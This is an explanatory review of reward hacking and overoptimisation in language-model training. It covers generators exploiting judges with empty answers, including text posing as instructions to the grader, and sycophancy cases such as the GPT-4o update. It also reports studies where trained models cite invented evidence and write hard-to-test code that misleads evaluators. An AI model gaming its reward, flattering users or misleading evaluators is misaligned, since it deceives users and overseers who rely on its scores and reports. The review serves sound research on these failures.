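### Predicting which weakness a generator will exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict, before training, which exploit a generator will find first. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference solution. The researchers examined 14 kinds of empty answer that can fool such judges, including stray punctuation, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the grader.

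The prediction of which exploit a generator will learn multiplies how often the generator writes a kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose 4% of the generator's answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 30% of those, while 0.3% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90%. With 256 answers per training step, the first kind receives about 3.1 rewards per step and the second 0.7. In the main experiments, a kind of answer became established after receiving between 234 and 804 rewards. At its initial rate, the second kind would receive only about 207 in 300 steps, so the first is the more likely exploit even though the judge rejects it more often.

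Only 19 of the 174,760 initial answers from the generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, were of any of the 14 kinds, so Lyu and colleagues added empty answers to its fine-tuning data. Each kind made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. The researchers then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's scores as the only reward and no KL penalty.

The generator exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The combined measure correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in 6 and the generator's frequency alone in 2. The 12 runs started from three fine-tuned generators, so they are not independent. But the combined measure was also correct in six further runs whose fine-tuning data contained only two kinds of empty answer, chosen so that one of the two simpler measures would be wrong. It was correct in three of four runs in which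 a rule blocked one kind of exploit.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another was 93.3% accurate, but on hard problems the generator exploited the first judge in all three runs and the second in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of answers to these problems early in training, so an accepted empty answer got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 relative to its group. On easy problems, where they accepted nearly two thirds of answers, the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which might account for some of the difference.

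Without the added empty answers, the generator exploited no weakness within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which weakness a generator exploits first when it already writes several kinds of empty answer, but not how often generators exploit weaknesses in ordinary training. They used one small generator and judges that scored mathematical answers, so the prediction remains untested on rubrics.

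### A critic whose claims something else checks

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit the judge to pointing out a possible fault and leave an outside check to decide whether it is real. The judge, a language model called the critic, reads an answer and names the claim most likely to be wrong, or a test that a program is likely to fail. If the check confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The reasoning is that an answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a good critic makes it unnecessary to check them all.

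Wu and colleagues used their method, RLAC, to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies. FactScore, an automatic fact checker based on Wikipedia, checked claims during training. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. An existing method that checks every claim reached 86.7% but used 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training on a reward model's scores reached 72.3%. FactScore also measured the final results, so its errors could have inflated the figures for both methods that trained on it.

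The critic has to keep learning as the generator improves, just as GAD's discriminator did. With a four-billion-parameter generator, freezing the critic reduced the number of correct claims per biography from 21.6 to 17.8. The share of claims that were correct rose slightly, from 81.7% to 82.5%, because the generator made fewer claims. Replacing the fact checker's verdicts with random ones lowered accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model.

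On programming problems, RLAC raised an instruction-tuned model's average score from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests. The difference is small, but RLAC used only 2,000 of the 22,000 training problems. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to work for stories too. But no fact checker or test can confirm that a plot is dull, so the outside check would have to be a judge.

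## How true quality falls while the score rises

Overoptimisation means training against a scorer past the point where true quality stops rising. It can happen even with a scorer that is nearly always right. Suppose a reference model writes four texts, and the scorer is right about the first three but gives the highest score to the last, which is worthless.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
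| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| True quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

On the reference model's text, this scorer gives the right score 95% of the time. If we sample two of these texts at random, it ranks the worse one higher only 4.5% of the time. The next table shows the optimal distribution under a KL penalty of weight β, which we get by multiplying each text's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

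| β | Probability of text 4 | Average score | Average true quality | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.71 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 3.84 | 0.12 | 2.61 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3.00 |

True quality peaks at a β of about 1.9. Until then, text 4 gains probability mostly from text 1, which is just as worthless, while text 3 also becomes more common. After that, text 1 has little probability left to lose, so text 4 gains more and more of its probability from texts 2 and 3.

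The error comes to dominate because its low starting probability is fixed, while the effect of its score grows without limit as β falls. Text 4 starts out three times less probable than text 3 but scores 2 points more, so the optimum multiplies its odds against text 3 by exp(2/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 2, 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. If text 4 were a thousand times rarer than it is, it would still overtake text 3, but at β = 0.25 instead of 1.8.

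The derivative of average true quality with respect to 1/β is the covariance of quality and score among the texts the generator currently writes. Weakening the penalty slightly therefore raises average quality if better texts still tend to score higher, and lowers it if they tend to score lower. In the example, the correlation between quality and score is 0.56 in the reference model's text and −0.48 at β = 1, although the scorer hasn't changed. So a developer can't tell from the scorer's accuracy on the reference model's text how far it is safe to train.

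### Errors that do no harm

Many scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks texts perfectly, so selecting by its score can't systematically lower quality. If the scorer above had given text 4 a score of −4 instead of 4, the error would have been just as large, but training would have avoided a worthless text.

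True quality falls because the scoring model overestimates some texts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many texts is likely to have a score that is too high.

Khalaf and colleagues write that as optimisation gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They state a theorem that these are the only possibilities for best-of-n and some similar methods, whatever the relationship between score and quality, but this is too general. Suppose four texts, in order of increasing score, have qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is a hundred times rarer than the one before. The best of 1,000 samples is then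 usually the second text, the best of 100,000 the third and the best of ten million the fourth, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-n when quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, as it does in the first example.

True quality can also stay flat. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a score that rewarded surface features of its answers. The score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero.

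### A large reward model in place of people

Plotting true quality against the amount of training requires many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then learned from 90,000 of these labels.

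Gao and colleagues optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, as true quality does in the four-text example. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

```
best-of-n:               G(d) = d (a − b d)
reinforcement learning:  G(d) = d (a − b log d)
```

Here G is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. The positive numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first and b how soon the scorer's errors catch up. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve:

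```
best-of-n:               a − 2bd = 0           d = a/(2b)           G = a²/(4b)
reinforcement learning:  a − b log d − b = 0   d = exp(a/b − 1)     G = b exp(a/b − 1)
```

The gold score for best-of-n peaks at the distance d = a/(2b), which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. Best-of-n loses its entire gain by the time d reaches twice its value at the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its gain when d reaches e times its value at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

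For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank all the texts the generator might write by score, and let u be the fraction of its output that scores below a given text. A single sample is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n samples has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If ties are negligible, averaging the log of that density over the selected texts gives:

```
KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n
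```

because log u averages −1/n for the selected texts. With n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit when logs are natural), so d is 1.78. Going further takes many more samples, since 1,000 give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10. If a were 1 and b were 0.28, the best n would be about 64, with a gold gain of 0.89, and by n = 60,000 the gain would have fallen to 0.36.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They tried alternatives without this flaw, but those had other drawbacks, such as worse extrapolation or an extra parameter to fit.

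### What moves the peak

Larger scorers gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every scorer size, and only *b* changed, falling as the scorer grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, small changes in *b* shift it considerably. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the gold gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

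Training on more comparisons also helped, but scorers of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. New comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. A scorer that guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

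A larger generator did not exploit the scorer more. The generator with six billion parameters started from a better gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the small scorer's score and the gold score was also about the same for both. This is surprising, since a more capable generator might be expected to find the scorer's errors faster, but Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes.

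The KL penalty raised the small scorer's score at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the best gold score available there, so it widened the gap between the two. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score started to fall at a much larger divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small scorer, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

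### Why noise alone doesn't explain the fall

One might expect a noisy scorer to produce such a curve by itself. But suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. The average quality of texts with a given score is then:

```
average quality = score × var(quality) / ( var(quality) + var(noise) )
```

If quality and the scorer's error have equal variances, texts that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and texts that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Half the gain in score comes from the scorer's error, but average quality still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to the generator's drift away from the kind of text that the scorer learned from. For example, longer answers may tend to be better in the training comparisons, but this pattern may not hold for much longer answers.

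### What a synthetic "true" score misses

The gold score also comes from a model that makes errors. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n selected using a small scorer with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer selected | Small scorer | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
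| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural vulnerability | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, yet the gold model gives the pothole a higher score. An experiment that treats the gold score as true quality would record the move from sponge to pothole as an improvement. All the models also came from the GPT-3 family, so the small and large scorers may share errors that the comparison can't detect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want. The measured fall reflects only disagreement between a small scorer and a large one. A fall in quality is not in doubt, because Stiennon and colleagues had already seen one when people judged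 their over-optimised summaries.

The choice of gold model also complicates the comparison of scorers in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. Smaller judges learned from its choices, some giving their verdicts immediately and others reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues then trained story generators with an online form of DPO, in which a small judge compares new pairs of the generator's own stories.

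Training a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. A generator trained against this judge reached a gold Elo rating (computed from wins and losses) of 803, then fell to 501. At the same step, a generator trained against the untrained judge was at 542. The more accurate judge therefore gave a higher peak but a worse final result.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate judges produced the generator with the higher peak. With judges and generators of four billion parameters, that peak was 961. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold model also gave its verdicts immediately, and the immediate judges may have shared some of its errors, which would make their generators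 look better. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### Overoptimisation without a separate scorer

DPO has no separate scorer to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference of log ratios. They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with ones written by people.

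As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest generators did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest generators got worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and its largest generator showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment confirms that the win rate rises and then falls, but doesn't show which of these two formulas is better.

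Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which don't determine how probable unjudged answers should be. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model writes them equally often. The data contain two comparisons, in which one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A generator that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged, and writes A and B equally rarely. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that did not appear in the data.

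### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty can protect true quality from a scorer's errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They find that the answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, as 1/x³ does.

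Suppose the generator leaves almost all its text unchanged but raises the probability of a score above a threshold t to 10/t. Those texts score at least t, so this adds about 10 to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence this change requires when the reference model's probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and when it is exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
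| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the generator can gain the same 10 points with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name overstates the harm. If the extreme scores come from errors, nearly all the generator's text is as good as before, and overall quality stays about the same. Training is also unlikely to find such a solution, because in the first row the reference model writes a text that scores above 1,000 only once in a billion samples.

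With lighter tails, errors that are independent of quality do little damage. The optimum multiplies each text's probability by exp((quality + error)/β), which is exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). Because of this independence, the first factor changes quality exactly as training with a perfect scorer would at the same β. The second factor favours texts whose errors raise their scores, which increases KL divergence but does not lower quality.

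Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Generating the best such sequence 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A better search might find worse cases, but text generators do not seem able to get large scores from these reward models with little KL divergence.

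Light-tailed independent errors shouldn't make true quality fall, so they don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, as in the four-text example, where the only overestimated text is a worthless one. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be a problem. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for texts more than 1 away from the average, and the rest have noise with standard deviation 2 added to their scores. Among texts that score 5 or more, mediocre ones raised by noise outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to 1. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected texts approaches 1 but goes no higher, because the best of the mediocre texts need the least noise to pass. Kwa and colleagues say incorrectly that it returns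 to 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this kind of case weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless. In the strong version it is harmful, as with text 4. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) concludes that dropping the assumption of independence can turn the weak version into the strong one when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not.

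### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which the true quality of texts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a scorer learns from M comparisons and the generator may move at most K nats from the reference model, then:

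```
gain in true quality ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

where p is the fraction of all texts that are possible answers to a given prompt. The limit from K reflects how slowly the best of many samples improves. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and best-of-n with that many samples costs a little less than log n nats. Gao and colleagues saw similar growth in their experiments, where the small scorers' scores eventually rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

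The limit from M has a similar cause. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM can answer the prompt. The data contain no information about any other text, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM texts.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each scorer, they recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then repeated the test, reweighting the same answers by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty.

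A straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain (R²), and 95–96% when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, while log M came closer. For the smallest scorer, log M had an R² of 0.990 with clean labels, against 0.992 for √(log M), and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger scorers, √(log M) fitted better with clean labels. Each fit has only ten points, so a high R² is not hard to reach.

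The returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a looser limit risks overoptimisation. Their formula doesn't show that risk, since it levels off as K increases and never falls. The scorer in their proof gives each text its expected quality given all the comparisons. This already discounts uncertain texts, so the generator's average score equals its average true quality and optimising further can't hurt. Real scorers lack this property, so the formula describes how high true quality can peak but not what happens afterwards. Their experiments also only selected or reweighted stored answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels,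 and with a generator trained on the scores, to future work.

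## Where a scorer's errors come from and how they appear in text

Training lowers true quality when the scorer overrates texts that the generator can learn to write. The scorer may overrate a text because some labels in the scorer's training data were wrong, because the text has a feature that appeared in good texts in that data without making them good, or because the data contained nothing like the text. The scorer may also have accurately learned a mistaken judgment from its raters.

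### Three flaws built into Sudoku

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) created the first three kinds of error on purpose. They used Sudoku because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator received at least the first 36 of a grid's 81 numbers and wrote the rest. A classifier trained on labelled grids then scored the completed grid by estimating the probability that it was valid.

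In the first experiment, 500 of the million training grids were invalid but labeled "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. In the second, the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the last row, as nine random digits nearly always do. In the third, every training grid ended in 1, so the classifier learned nothing about other endings.

| Flaw in the training grids | Classifier's accuracy on test grids | Average score of generated grids | Generated grids that were valid |
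| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels on grids ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Repeats in nearly all invalid last rows | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| No endings other than 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

(The second row's scores and validity cover the first 1,500 training steps.) High test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the test grids had the same flaws as the training grids.

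In the first experiment, about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7. Only one training label in 2,000 was wrong, but the label was wrong on every grid ending in 7, so the classifier had no correctly labeled examples of such grids. A generator trained by likelihood on the same "valid" grids, including the 500 bad ones, still produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Likelihood training reproduced the errors at roughly the rate at which they occurred in the data, while training on the score made them much more common.

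In the second experiment, the generator learned to avoid repeats in the last row. Invalid grids without a repeat scored 0.983 on average, almost as high as the 0.999 for valid ones. In the third experiment, the classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings.

Pang and colleagues found similar errors in translation. They trained a scorer on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the mistakes. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct, and after training, more than three quarters of the generator's translations contained one. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", and the generator wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In summarisation, missing data led to errors. The scorer had never been trained on a summary shorter than seven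 tokens, and more than 90% of the summaries the generator learned to write had at most two.

These experiments used small models and show that each flaw can ruin a generator, but they don't measure how often this happens. In the Sudoku experiments, the researchers also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest score, which favours exploitation.

### When the raters are wrong

A scorer that predicts its raters' choices perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' raters, for example, often preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, so a perfect model of them would reward copying. More comparisons from the same people would make the scorer match this preference more closely. Raters may also favour wording simply because it is familiar.

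### The compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains these failures with a single idea, the proxy compression hypothesis. Quality has many components, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a scorer compresses them into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can then get the same score, and training pushes the generator towards whichever is easier to produce. If developers keep retraining both models, the two may also develop the same blind spots.

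Quality falls only if the scorer rates some bad texts above better ones, or if training misses the optimum in a way that favours the easier text. Reducing quality to one number isn't harmful in itself, since the survey also defines true quality as a single number computed from these components. Tied scores don't necessarily lower quality either, because the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of valid to fabricated proofs when both get the same score.

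Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis by reinterpreting other researchers' results and report no test of their own. A direct test might compare scorers that are equally accurate but measure different numbers of components. They also call reward hacking inevitable, which goes beyond the evidence, since many scoring errors do no harm.

### Length

Good answers are often longer than bad ones because they are more complete. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from score-based training comes from length alone. They trained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains language-model replies that were made deliberately better or worse.

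| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

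The researchers calculated the third row by grouping answers into 20-token bands and measuring how much scores rose within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same band. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

The win rates compare each generator with the likelihood-trained model it started from. Training on a score that depended only on length, and was highest at a chosen target length, did about as well as training on the reward model. The language models that judged the answers may favour long ones, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the length-trained generator's answers but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the generator had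 to add description instead. The extra length may therefore have been partly useful, but the reward model seems to have contributed little else.

The WebGPT comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Another change to its training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

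Some of the growth in length may come not from the scorer but from the division by answer length in popular implementations of PPO.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that such evaluations show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it.

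Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. Even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points.

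The researchers then tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception, and the reward model scored a correction and an answer that agreed persuasively. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model.

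Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, and probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model through best-of-n selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but doing so through reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

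Agreement is often appropriate, so a preference for agreeable answers isn't necessarily an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took this into account when examining three sets of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a data set designed to represent diverse values.

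Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is appropriate. Data from Chatbot Arena fit this conclusion less well, because the difference there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they may be choosing the answer that flatters them.

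The same researchers also tested whether a scorer can cause sycophancy. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, a language model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on a three-billion-parameter model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% with the opposite rubrics. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. Because only the rubric differed, this is good evidence of a causal effect, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

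Much sycophancy may come from training that happens before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

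The 92% figure can understate the effect of preference training. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, one model scored 72.1% after its initial training on general text, 84.8% after likelihood training on example answers and 92.0% after preference training, so the last stage contributed more than a third of the total increase. Yang and colleagues also note that many of the example answers were written by other language models that had already been through preference training. Two of the three models were trained with DPO and the third with a related method, so the study didn't test training against a separate reward model.

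An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests that changing the reward can make a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon reported that the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

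In a follow-up published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Internal testers had raised concerns, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its explanation is plausible, especially since the model was flattering the same people who rated it. However, OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the withdrawal doesn't show how much of the change came from the new reward.

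### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a score makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter generator read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which was correct. In the other task, a generator of the same size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

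For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they had the scorer accept any program that passed the two simplest tests available. A correct program had to pass about 34.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialised reward model | Programming |
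| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in evaluators' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. If we treat it as constant, the table implies that approved wrong answers rose by 8.4, 10.8 and 14.4 points as a share of all answers. Approved right answers rose by 1.0 point in the first case, fell by 4.8 in the second and stayed the same in the third. Nearly all the additional approval therefore went to wrong answers.

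The trained generators cited selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read and failed only on tests the evaluators hadn't thought of. Training makes whatever earns a high score more probable, so these behaviors can arise without any intention to deceive.

The programming scorer is a clear case of copying raters' mistakes. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and true correctness. The experiment shows that training against such a scorer can make people worse judges of the output. But the evaluators had little time, and on the reading task they were not much better than chance even before that training. The effect might be smaller with more careful checking.

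### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear but harmless example of a scorer's error spreading through a commercial model. The company's models began often mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was investigating complaints that the model was too familiar, and checked these two words only because a safety researcher had noticed them.

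The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a response with Nerdy mentioned the word about 78 times as often as one without it.

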